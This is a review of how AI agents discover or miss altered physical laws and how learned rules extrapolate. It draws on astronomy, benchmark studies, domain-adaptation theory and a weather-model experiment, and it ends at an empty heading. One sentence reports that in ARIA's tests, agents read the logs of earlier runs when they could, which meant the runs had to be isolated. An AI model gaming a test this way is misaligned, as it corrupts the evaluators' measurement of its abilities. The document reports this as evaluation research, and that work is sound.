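With measurements, the size of an error matters as well as the number of errors. If errors follow a bell curve, recording an error of k standard deviations takes k²/(2 ln 2) more bits than recording no error. That is 6.5 bits for three standard deviations and 72 bits for ten. Among 1,000 measurements, about three will be off by more than three standard deviations by chance, so they are no reason to look for a new rule. An error of ten standard deviations needs an explanation, which may be that someone wrote down the wrong digit. Repeating the measurement is usually the easiest way to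 find out.

### Uranus and Mercury

A real exception still does not show which assumption has failed. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer needs a law of gravity, a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, their masses, and reliable observations of its past positions. When the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong.

By the mid-1840s, Uranus was about a thirtieth of a degree from its predicted place, and some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law held so far from the Sun. Leverrier and Adams kept the law and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the position Leverrier had calculated.

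In 1859 Leverrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The long axis of its orbit was turning 38 arcseconds per century faster than the known planets could explain. Astronomers later revised the figure to 43, about a hundredth of a degree. Leverrier again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. A French doctor claimed to have seen it cross the Sun, and astronomers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but nobody confirmed a sighting. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without any extra body. Nordström's rival theory turns the axis slightly in the wrong direction, so Mercury's orbit already favored Einstein's theory years before the eclipse of 1919.

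In 1859, choosing the explanation with the shortest description would probably have meant accepting Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A new planet takes about seven numbers to describe, six for its orbit and one for its mass, and nobody had a better law of gravity. Trying the change that took the fewest numbers to describe worked for Uranus but failed for Mercury. Further observation distinguished the two cases, as astronomers found Neptune where the calculation had put it but did not find Vulcan.

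In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out an even simpler change. Mercury's orbit would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same exponent would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds per century. By 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out, and with it Hall's explanation of Mercury.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives similar advice to builders of automated research systems. An observation may count against a parameter, a local mechanism, a whole theory, an experimental method or a source of data, and a system should revise its beliefs at the appropriate level. It should also allow that all its current models may be inadequate, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses under consideration. Someone who considered only two explanations for Mercury's orbit, a single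 planet or a ring of small bodies near the Sun, would have become nearly certain of a false one.

### Expected information gain

A reasoner that can run experiments does not have to wait for exceptions to turn up. It can calculate in advance how much each possible test would help. If it gives its hypotheses probabilities p, its uncertainty in bits is

−Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. This is zero when one hypothesis is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a test is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the test, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

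*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated room in which, when a red ball hits a blue one, the red ball turns blue and the blue ball turns red. Colliding balls may exchange colours, or each ball may flip to the other colour whatever it hits. Suppose the room has two red balls and one blue, and the two rules are equally likely.

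| Colliding balls | If balls exchange colours | If each ball flips | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First red and blue | Red turns blue, blue turns red | Red turns blue, blue turns red | 0 bits |
| Second red and blue | Red turns blue, blue turns red | Red turns blue, blue turns red | 0 bits |
| Both reds | Both stay red | Both turn blue | 1 bit |

A single collision between the two reds would show which rule is right, whereas a thousand collisions between red and blue would fit both. The test yields less information if the reasoner already strongly favours one rule or cannot trust its instruments. If it gives one rule a probability of 90 per cent, the test yields 0.47 bits of information on average. If the rules are equally likely but the camera reports the wrong outcome one time in ten, the average is 0.53 bits.

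The choice of test matters more when there are many hypotheses. Suppose 1,000 rules are equally likely. If half of them predict one outcome of a test and half predict the other, the test provides one bit of information, and about ten such tests identify the right rule. A test that can only confirm or eliminate one rule provides about 0.011 bits, and a reasoner would need about 500 of these on average.

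This calculation covers only the hypotheses on the reasoner's list, which may all be wrong, as the explanations of Mercury's orbit were before 1915. Murphy's agent therefore checks how well its best model fits the data, and if the fit is poor, it prompts a language model for new hypotheses. Otherwise it uses ordinary numerical methods, without the language model, to weigh the hypotheses and choose the experiments.

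Murphy tested the agent on simulated enzyme reactions with seven adjustable inputs. The agent began with three measurements and chose 22 more. After the same number of experiments, it predicted results under new conditions much better than the agent from *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which combines a language model with a search for formulas. In one run, the fit was poor after 6 experiments and again after 15, and the second request for candidate laws produced one that sharply reduced the error. But the initial list given to Murphy's agent contained nine standard reaction mechanisms, and the test reactions were nine standard mechanisms and 48 combinations, so the list probably gave it a considerable advantage.

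### Fifteen rooms and no instructions

Calculating the value of a test does not help a system that has not realised there is anything to investigate. Yang and colleagues built LongChang, the set of simulated rooms that includes the colour-changing balls, to find out whether language models realise by themselves that there is something to investigate. One of its 15 scenes has ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. In one of them, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, a force drives a red ball north except during the ten seconds after someone pushes or throws something. The researchers explained the controls but asked the model only to explore freely and report what it learned. It had up to 100 turns to push, throw and carry objects, and it could build apparatus such as a pendulum.

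A report counted as a discovery if it identified the altered law, including the conditions under which the law applies, and if the recorded experiments supported all its claims. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged both criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had three runs in each altered scene and made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7 per cent). The other 11 models made none.

The models that scored zero did so for different reasons. Claude Opus 5, from the AI company Anthropic, identified the altered law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check for evidence. Six other models also failed that check every time. The remaining four passed it occasionally but never identified a law. A single unsupported claim fails a report, so the check may be harder to pass for models that explore for longer and therefore have more to report. Opus 5 averaged 86 turns and Astra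 39.

Astra had the opposite weakness to Opus 5. The evidence supported 97.6 per cent of its reports, but only 19.0 per cent identified the law. In one scene it correctly reported that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but it did not work out how the attraction depends on distance or whether other red balls would behave the same way. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because Astra still stopped after about 41. Its success rate was 14.3 per cent, one discovery fewer than with the shorter limit.

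Yang and colleagues also told Astra that the scene might have unusual laws and gave it a clue about each one. Its discoveries rose from 7 to 12, a success rate of 28.6 per cent, and it needed fewer turns. The increase in discoveries could be luck. If it is real, some of Astra's earlier failures came from not knowing what to look for. Even with the clues, Astra still failed in most runs.

Some models also reported exceptions that did not exist. Across the 12 models, the judge rejected 36.1 per cent of the reports on the ordinary scene because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary events without adequate evidence. For example, DeepSeek-Flash gave a ball equal pushes and saw it travel farther on a grey tile, so it concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, and a difference in starting speed would explain the result just as well. Starting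 the ball from rest would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Combining laws made the scenes even harder. Language models designed three new scenes around a mistake that Astra had made and then corrected in the scene with the northward force. Astra did not find the complete law in any of them. In one scene, the red and blue balls repel each other except during the ten seconds after a push. Astra identified the repulsion in one run but missed the pause.

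### Worlds with hidden parts

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds of moving particles for agents, which are language models that can take actions and see the results. They told the agents from the start to look for strange laws, warning that the physics might differ from ours. In each of up to 16 rounds, an agent chose where to release test particles, how fast they should move and when to measure them, then received their paths with 5 per cent noise. At the end it submitted a written explanation and a program for predicting motion. An agent passed if its program predicted new paths with an error below 10 per cent and its explanation scored at least 0.9 out of 1 when a language model graded it against a human-written rubric.

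The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.7, passed half the worlds when given five attempts at each, and 26.4 per cent when given one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 36.4 per cent with five attempts and 21.7 per cent with one. Both learned more from experiments they chose themselves than from random ones, while the open-source models did about equally well with either.

The agents consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure. One world contains ten invisible sources of force, a version of the problem Leverrier solved for Uranus, but neither leading agent proposed an unseen body in any run. Opus 4.7 instead attributed a stronger pull to the visible particles. In one run it measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce and explained the excess as noise and the chaotic effects of close encounters. Close encounters magnify small errors, but the excess was large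 enough to justify another experiment.

In another world, the particles belong to three species that exert forces of different strengths, and one species' force has the opposite sign. In all ten runs, the two agents ended up assigning every particle the same strength. In two of its runs, Opus 4.7 had worked out from the data that the particles differed, but it discarded this as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern). Counting bits would have been a useful check, because assigning each particle to one of three species takes about 1.6 bits once, whereas the motion left unexplained would take additional bits to describe in every new experiment.

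GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately than Opus 4.7 but explained it slightly less well. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to choose a law early and then adjust its numbers. As with the networks trained on orbits, accurate prediction did not require the right law.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports similarly uneven results. ARIA, a research funding agency, built a system called Albert with separate roles for exploring, proposing hypotheses, choosing one to test and running the experiment. It tested Albert in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal relationships world. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found two of the chemistry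 rules and all the causal ones. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, it found no more than three with either model.

These figures are generous. ARIA counted the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong rules, so a system would lose nothing by proposing many. In LongChang, by contrast, one unsupported claim was enough to fail. Language models did the scoring, though people checked many of the results. ARIA also found that agents would look through the logs of earlier runs when they could reach them, so it had to isolate the runs to make sure that agents discovered the rules themselves.

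The NewtonBench benchmark gives its agents more of the answer in advance. An agent must recover an altered version of a known law in each task, and there are 27 tasks in each of 12 areas of physics, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). *LLM-AutoSciLab* notes that the agent already knows which variables matter. Wiemann and colleagues report that leading models still scored only about 30 per cent on the complex tasks, and about half that when the measurements had a little noise.

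Knowing familiar laws can also make exceptions harder to find. In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pairs of environments, one with a published law and one with an altered version. With four preset observations, the models recovered the exact formulas of classical laws in between 18 and 67 per cent of attempts, but never recovered the altered formulas. Zhao and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the real laws kept the models from accepting the altered ones. That knowledge must have helped the models recover the original formulas, but four observations may be too few for any reasoner to identify an unfamiliar one, so reluctance to accept the altered laws may not be the only reason the models failed.

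### Noticing, testing or concluding?

A system can miss a law by overlooking an anomaly, running the wrong tests, or drawing the wrong conclusion from good tests. Wiemann and colleagues examined 50 runs in which the two strongest agents' programs failed to predict motion accurately enough, and assigned each failure to one stage.

| What went wrong | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never extracted the relevant signal from the data | 1 | 0 |
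| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| Saw the signal but drew the wrong inference | 10 | 5 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 |
| Had the right idea but wrote a faulty program | 8 | 8 |

Only one run failed because the agent did not see the signal, but the agents knew that the physics might be strange, which made the signal much easier to notice. Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including its own, and many runs failed for more than one reason. When it classified the same 50 runs by missing skill, 15 failed mainly because the agent did not consider the right kind of law. Another 9, including 8 of Opus 4.7's own, failed because the agent measured what its favourite hypothesis predicted and ran no test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

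LongChang gave no warning, and there too a model could notice an anomaly without investigating it. In the scene with the northward force, both Astra and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the red ball start moving while they were holding the blue one. Gemini continued with its planned tests. Astra postponed its plan, timed the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball would stop the red one again, and found the law.

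Agents fail to act on evidence in more ordinary settings too. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes biology tasks in which researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from the data. Agents based on Claude models still earned 77 per cent of the credit. They often noticed a problem with the data but gave the original answer anyway. Reversing the evidence often did not change the answer either.

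Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues analysed agents' written reasoning in eight scientific fields for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). According to Wiemann and colleagues' summary, the agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of these records and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26 per cent, even when they reached the right answer. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer, so some agents may have used evidence they did not mention. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent left to plan its own work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to more hypotheses, without stating what it now believed. The agent did state its beliefs under a protocol that required it to record each one and the evidence for every change.

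Testing seems to be easier when the candidate formulas are known. In one part of SciGame, the model received the original and altered formulas and had to find out which one applied. In the environments based on recent papers, Astra did so with a single experiment more than 95 per cent of the time. Another part gave it no candidates and required only accurate predictions, not the exact formula. There it solved 30.6 per cent of the altered environments within eight experiments it chose itself, compared with 65.3 per cent when it received eight preset observations. This comparison makes its choices look worse than they were, because an attempt that continued to a ninth experiment counted as unsolved at eight. Even so, Astra did much better at choosing between two formulas than at finding one unaided.

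Across these experiments, the systems' main weakness lies between noticing an anomaly and choosing between explicit rival hypotheses. They often notice the anomaly but do not treat it as important, do not come up with the kind of law that would explain it, or stop before testing the law's limits. GPT-5.5 mostly lacked the right hypothesis, Opus 4.7 more often had the evidence and misused it, and Astra was careful but stopped early. All the worlds are small simulations, most of the scores come from language models, and the failure analysis covers two models that now have successors.

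Some of the missing habits can be learned from experience. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) gave agents physics puzzles and had a language model turn their successes and failures into short pieces of advice for later attempts. In one puzzle, a ball dropped onto a catapult has to throw a second ball to position 3.50. A drop from height −0.5 threw it to 4.78. Raising the drop to 0.0 should have shortened the throw moderately, but the ball landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. The language model advised treating such a jump as a sign that small adjustments would not work, and trying the midpoint. A drop from −0.25 threw the ball to 3.29, which was close enough.

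On the two hardest types of puzzle, the advice raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 6 to 100 per cent and from 0 to 76 per cent respectively. Advice also raised Claude Sonnet 5's average explanation score in one DiscoverPhysics world from 0.58 to 0.92, but that advice came from earlier runs in the same world and could have included the law. Chandra and colleagues provide better evidence of a general skill. Advice they drew only from easier puzzles raised success on the catapult from 11 to 44 per cent.

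## When does a learned rule hold outside the training data?

Advice that agents drew from easy physics puzzles also helped them with a harder one, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance. Whether a rule holds for a new kind of case depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones and on whether a single rule can work for both. The best-known theorem on the subject treats these two conditions separately.

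### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a learner with plenty of labelled examples from one distribution, the source. It has to make predictions for another distribution, the target, from which it has few labels or none. Suppose it picks a rule h from a set of rules H, each of which answers yes or no. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, the bound is

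target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ

The source error is the share of old cases that h gets wrong, which engineers can estimate from examples they held back.

The term d/2 measures how far apart the two distributions are in terms of disagreements between rules in H. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of these rules, between how often a pair disagrees on old cases and how often it disagrees on new ones. If two spam filters in H disagree on 2 per cent of old emails and 30 per cent of new ones, d/2 is at least 0.28. Estimating d/2 takes no labels, because it depends only on how often the rules disagree and not on which of them is right.

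The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves. If the best rule, h*, gets 1 per cent of source cases and 3 per cent of target cases wrong, λ is 0.04.

The proof compares h with h*. On new cases, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The rate at which the two rules disagree is at most d/2 higher on new cases than on old ones, and on old cases they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus d/2 plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors. If the source error is 0.02, d/2 is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, the target error is at most 0.16.

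Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new distribution. Suppose a program sorts comments into praise and complaints, and is wrong about 2 per cent of those on one forum. On a second forum, people post exactly the same comments in the same proportions, so d is zero. If they mean the same things by these comments as people on the first forum do, the program is again wrong 2 per cent of the time, and λ is at most 0.04. If they are all being sarcastic, every label is reversed and the program is wrong 98 per cent of the time. λ is then 1, because any rule that is right about a comment on one forum is wrong about it on the other. The unlabelled comments are identical in both cases, so no analyst, however intelligent, could use them to work out which case is true.

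*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) states that this term cannot be estimated without target labels. A few labels from the sarcastic forum would expose the problem. Detecting smaller differences takes more labels, since 100 labelled comments estimate an error rate of 10 per cent only to within about 6 percentage points.

Engineers sometimes try to reduce d by training a network to represent old and new cases similarly. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that this achieves little if the best shared rule is bad, and that it may remove differences that are relevant to the labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes the original authors' conclusion that when λ is large, there is no hope of learning a good target rule by training on the source alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which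 assumptions such learning needs and shows that no guarantee is possible unless the two distributions are related in some way.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. It is then given photographs in which that pixel is yellow, a change nobody seriously expects to confuse a working classifier. One rule labels a photograph "cat" when the animal is a cat. Another gives the same answers when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow. The rules agree on every training photograph but disagree on every new one, so d/2 takes its largest possible value, 1, and the bound allows any error.

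### Agreement inside a window

The colour of the pixel never varied in training, so no amount of training data could have distinguished those two rules. More often, rival rules differ slightly within the training range, and a learner with enough data could in principle detect the difference. Aguilar and colleagues calculated how much data that takes for a sine wave and its five-term polynomial.

Suppose two processes differ by a typical (root-mean-square) amount g within the observed window, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of s. Someone takes n measurements inside the window and uses any test at all to decide which process produced them. For at least one of the two processes, the test gives the right answer with a probability of no more than

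Φ(√n × g / 2s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a quantity following a bell curve falls below z standard deviations above its mean. If g is 0.001 and s is 0.1, then 100 measurements allow at most 52 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. With 10,000 measurements the limit is 69 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 108,000. The limit applies to every method that uses only data from the window, including the usual practice of testing a model on held-back examples. Outside the window, the two processes may differ by any amount.

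The sine wave and the polynomial resemble this example. Between −π and π they typically differ by about 0.0015. At x = 4, just past π, they differ by about 0.095, so one measurement there provides as much evidence as about 4,300 inside that range. At x = 5 they differ by about 1.05, and a single measurement with the same noise would practically settle which function is right. Aguilar and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data just past the boundary, which amounts to choosing an experiment for its expected information gain.

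A learner can also extrapolate badly when the data do contain the answer. Aguilar and colleagues compared x² with 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.25 in between. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. With their noise level of 0.2, the formula implies that about a dozen measurements between 1 and 2 could be enough to choose between these two candidates. But an ordinary network trained on x² in that range could fit other curves too, and it settled on one whose average error between 2 and 10 was 85 per cent.

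A straight line did much better on suitable axes. Plotting the logarithm of y against the logarithm of x turns x² into a straight line, and a line fitted there had an error of 3.2 per cent between 2 and 10. Plotting the logarithm of y against x itself straightens the exponential curve instead, and a line fitted to the same data on those axes had an error above 9,999 per cent. Even on suitable axes, the model had to be one that continues straight lines; a network given the logarithms of both quantities still had an error of 83 per cent.

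### Assumptions that allow extrapolation

Three results from 2026 describe conditions under which a learned rule holds outside the training data. Each depends on an assumption about the problem, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

Aaronson and colleagues assume that the true rule is sparse, meaning that it uses only a few of the available features. If the rule uses at most k features out of n, then roughly

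(D + k log n) / ε

training examples are enough, where ε is the error one is willing to accept and D measures how flexible the rules on those k features are. With high probability, every rule that uses at most k features and fits all the training examples will then have an error of at most ε on the new cases too. Searching among many features costs little, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n. The new cases must resemble the old ones in the features that the true rule or the learned rule uses, but they may differ in every other respect. A cat classifier that ignores the top-left pixel is therefore safe whatever colour the pixel becomes.

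The condition has to cover the learned rule's features as well as the true rule's, because a rule may fit the training examples while relying on something irrelevant. Preferring the sparsest rule removes some of these rules, such as the one that reverses its answer when the pixel is yellow, because it depends on the pixel as well as the animal. But if all the cats in the training photographs were indoors and all the dogs outdoors, a rule based on "indoors" would be as sparse as any rule about animals. The theorem would then not guarantee a correct answer for a photograph of a cat in a garden. A similar ambiguity can affect the goals a system learns during training, where a mistake may do more harm.

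Aaronson and colleagues apply the same idea to "grue". If the features are the time and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire, then "emeralds are green" uses one feature and "emeralds are grue" uses two. This works only because they assume that we observe the world through certain features and not others. A feature whose definition includes a date, as that of "bleen" does, could make grue the sparser rule. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few combinations of features. That version still holds when the axes are rotated, but a redefinition like the one behind grue is not a rotation.

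Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, assume instead that the target is extremely smooth. A function is holomorphic if a power series reproduces it around every point, even when its inputs are complex numbers. Solutions to many equations in physics depend on the equations' parameters in this way. Some such assumption is needed because small errors inside a range can become enormous outside it. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays within 0.001 of zero between −1 and 1 can be no larger than 0.042 at 1.1, but at 2 it can reach 262. For a polynomial of degree k at a point w, the error can grow by a factor of about ζ^k / 2, where

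ζ = w + √(w² − 1)

The same ζ determines how far the theorem allows one to extrapolate. In the simplest case, the training range of every input runs from −1 to 1 and the new range from −w to w. The main condition is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) × B < ε

Here B is the sum of one number per input, and each number is larger when the function is less smooth in that input. The constant ε describes how much roughness the function class allows, and is not the error in the formula for sparse rules. The value of p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the error shrinks with more data. If p is 1/2, the error with m noise-free examples falls roughly as 1/m. Extending every range by 10 per cent then requires B to be below 0.36ε, and doubling every range requires B to be below 0.02ε, a limit about 18 times smaller.

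Under these conditions, more training data reduce the error outside the training range towards zero. General-purpose bounds cannot guarantee this, because they add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions that more examples do not reduce. The condition is also easier to meet when many inputs matter only slightly, since it may be possible to extend the function much further along those inputs. Adcock and colleagues tested networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on simulated fluid flow. Errors outside the training distribution kept falling as the number of examples grew, though more slowly than errors inside it.

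Data from the training range cannot confirm that the target is as smooth as the theorem assumes. Someone has to know this already, for example because the target solves an equation they trust. Knowing that the target is holomorphic is also not enough to decide between the sine wave and the five-term polynomial, since both are holomorphic. The theorem's error bound includes a further term for noisy measurements.

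*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues for a stricter condition, that a model generalises outside its training data only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network can produce only straight pieces joined at corners. If it approximates x² between −1 and 4 with ten equal pieces that touch the curve at their ends, its error in that range never exceeds 0.0625. Beyond 4 it continues the last piece, which gives 61 at x = 10 instead of 100. More data would help it place the corners, but the pieces would still be straight. If the target is a straight line, the network can represent it exactly and continue it correctly.

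Rocha and colleagues also point out that distance from the training data is a poor guide to which predictions to trust. In one of their examples, the target is a wave whose frequency varies with distance from a centre. The training data determined the answers for 56.3 per cent of the distant cases, and a model that had recovered the exact rule could identify which ones. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong about these cases, and methods that measure distance from the data rated these cases the most uncertain.

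Their claim is too strong if a small error counts as success. Adcock and colleagues prove that ordinary networks, which only approximate the target, can be accurate some distance outside their training range. The claim is more convincing for predictions arbitrarily far outside that range, where any mismatch can grow. Rocha and colleagues add that in existing designs, people supply the exact structure by building in a symmetry or a conservation law. The same was true of the network that received sin x and cos x as inputs, and of the one that found Newton's force after researchers limited it to two past positions.

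### A weather model without strong cyclones

These assumptions can rarely be proved for real data, so researchers also test extrapolation directly by withholding part of the record from training. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the input for the next. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. AI weather models might be able to forecast one if they had learned from weaker storms how storms in general intensify.

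The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on global weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a third version with a random quarter missing but all the strong cyclones left in. Two more versions lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested all 25 models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

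The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them. Its predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started it from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee, which intensified very quickly in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm and gave no sign that the forecast was unreliable. The growth of small errors, which affects any weather forecast, cannot explain the difference, because the versions trained on strong cyclones predicted Lee's intensification fairly well, if about a day late. The smaller amount of data cannot explain it either, since the version trained with a random quarter of the data missing did about as well as the one trained on all of it.

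The training data included pressures that low in storms outside the tropics, but those examples did not help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. In the tropics, winds get markedly stronger as pressure falls. At higher latitudes the relationship is much looser, and very low pressure can occur with light winds. Checking each variable separately would not have flagged 960 hectopascals as unusual, because the training data lacked only the combination of that pressure with the other features of a tropical cyclone.

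Knowledge of strong cyclones transferred at least partly between ocean basins. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones predicted that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of them it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. The version trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did far better than the one trained without any strong cyclones. This surprised the researchers because the model's inputs implicitly reveal a storm's location, so it could have learned a separate rule for each basin. The remaining shortfall may come from having fewer strong storms to train on, since about half of those removed from the global record were in the western Pacific.

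Sun and colleagues found that standard measures of forecast quality did not reveal the failure. All the versions had similar scores for global and tropical weather and for weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong cyclones predicted the paths of the strong ones about as well as the others. Even the version that forecast strong cyclones well broke a basic law of cyclone physics, because its winds within about 200 kilometres of the centre did not match those implied by its pressure field. Its success therefore did not come from obeying this law, and Sun and colleagues doubt that building the law into the model would be enough to fix the forecasts.

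The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect similar results from other models that learn in the same way, but training those 25 times would have taken much more computing power. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* follows up directly on *Can AI weather models predict* and studies transfer between regions using the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024. Conventional forecasting still did better on record-breaking extremes in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

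Newer AI models forecast cyclones well when their training data includes strong ones. WeatherNext Cyclones learned from global weather data and a database of historical cyclones. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts for 2023 to 2025 were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other recent models on 178 cyclones and found that the operational ones improved on conventional forecasts in several respects, with larger relative gains near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. These results do not contradict the withholding experiment, because nobody had removed the strong storms from these models' training data. A model with a good record on severe cyclones may still be unable to predict one stronger than any before it.

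### Step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

Language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that this improves results. It could also help with unfamiliar problems, because a problem that is new as a whole may consist of familiar steps.

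*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. It assumes that a model applies the same predictor at every step and that each step resembles steps in the training data, but the model need not have seen the whole problem. The error from limited data then grows only as √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples of each kind of step. A problem with four times as many steps would therefore need four times as many examples of each kind of step to keep this error the same.

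Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that models fail at this kind of recombination. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem asked for two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer. The models got everything right on combinations from the training data. The table shows the results for new combinations, where "replace" and "move" stand for the two operations.

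| Combinations in training | New combination | Written steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move, move–replace, move–move | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move–replace | Replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the models carried out the operations in the order they were trained on. The order doesn't affect the result, so they reached the right answer by the wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. They also found that models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

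In the first row's training data, the second instruction was always "replace" when the first was "move". A model could therefore ignore the second instruction after a "move" and still get every training example right. On "move–move", that rule would give a correct first step and a wrong answer, which is the pattern in the table. The models apparently learned this rule rather than the intended one, which fitted the training data equally well. This also explains why including about 0.015 per cent of the unseen data in further training was enough for the models to learn the new combination quickly.

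Other tests in the study were impossible for any reasoner, including a person given the same examples. In one, the training data contained only "replace" and the test asked for "move", but nothing in training indicated what "move" meant.

The programmer Sean Goedecke raises broader objections in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* He argues that applying fixed operations to letters is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and turning back from a bad one. He also objects that we can't learn much about large models from one with only about 600,000 parameters, and that Zhao and colleagues call the models' reasoning a mirage without comparing it with how people reason. People also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields.

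The objection about model size is weaker than the others. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and for two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the letter problems. But fine-tuning a large model on a few combinations may teach it the same shortcut, so the fine-tuning results do not show how such a model reasons about problems in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that natural language is richer than their artificial tasks, and that nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can measure how far a test question lies from those models' training data.

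They also derive their own bound, in which the error on new problems is at most the training error, plus a penalty proportional to the distance between the training distribution and the new one, plus a term for the limited sample. When none of the new problems could have come from the training distribution, the penalty is so large that the bound permits any error. This doesn't show that the model must fail, because the bound only limits how large the error can be. The failures in the table are therefore compatible with the theory of familiar steps. Each operation was familiar on its own, but the models had learned what to do in the context of particular pairs, so the second step of a new pair was unfamiliar.

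### A test that models failed in March

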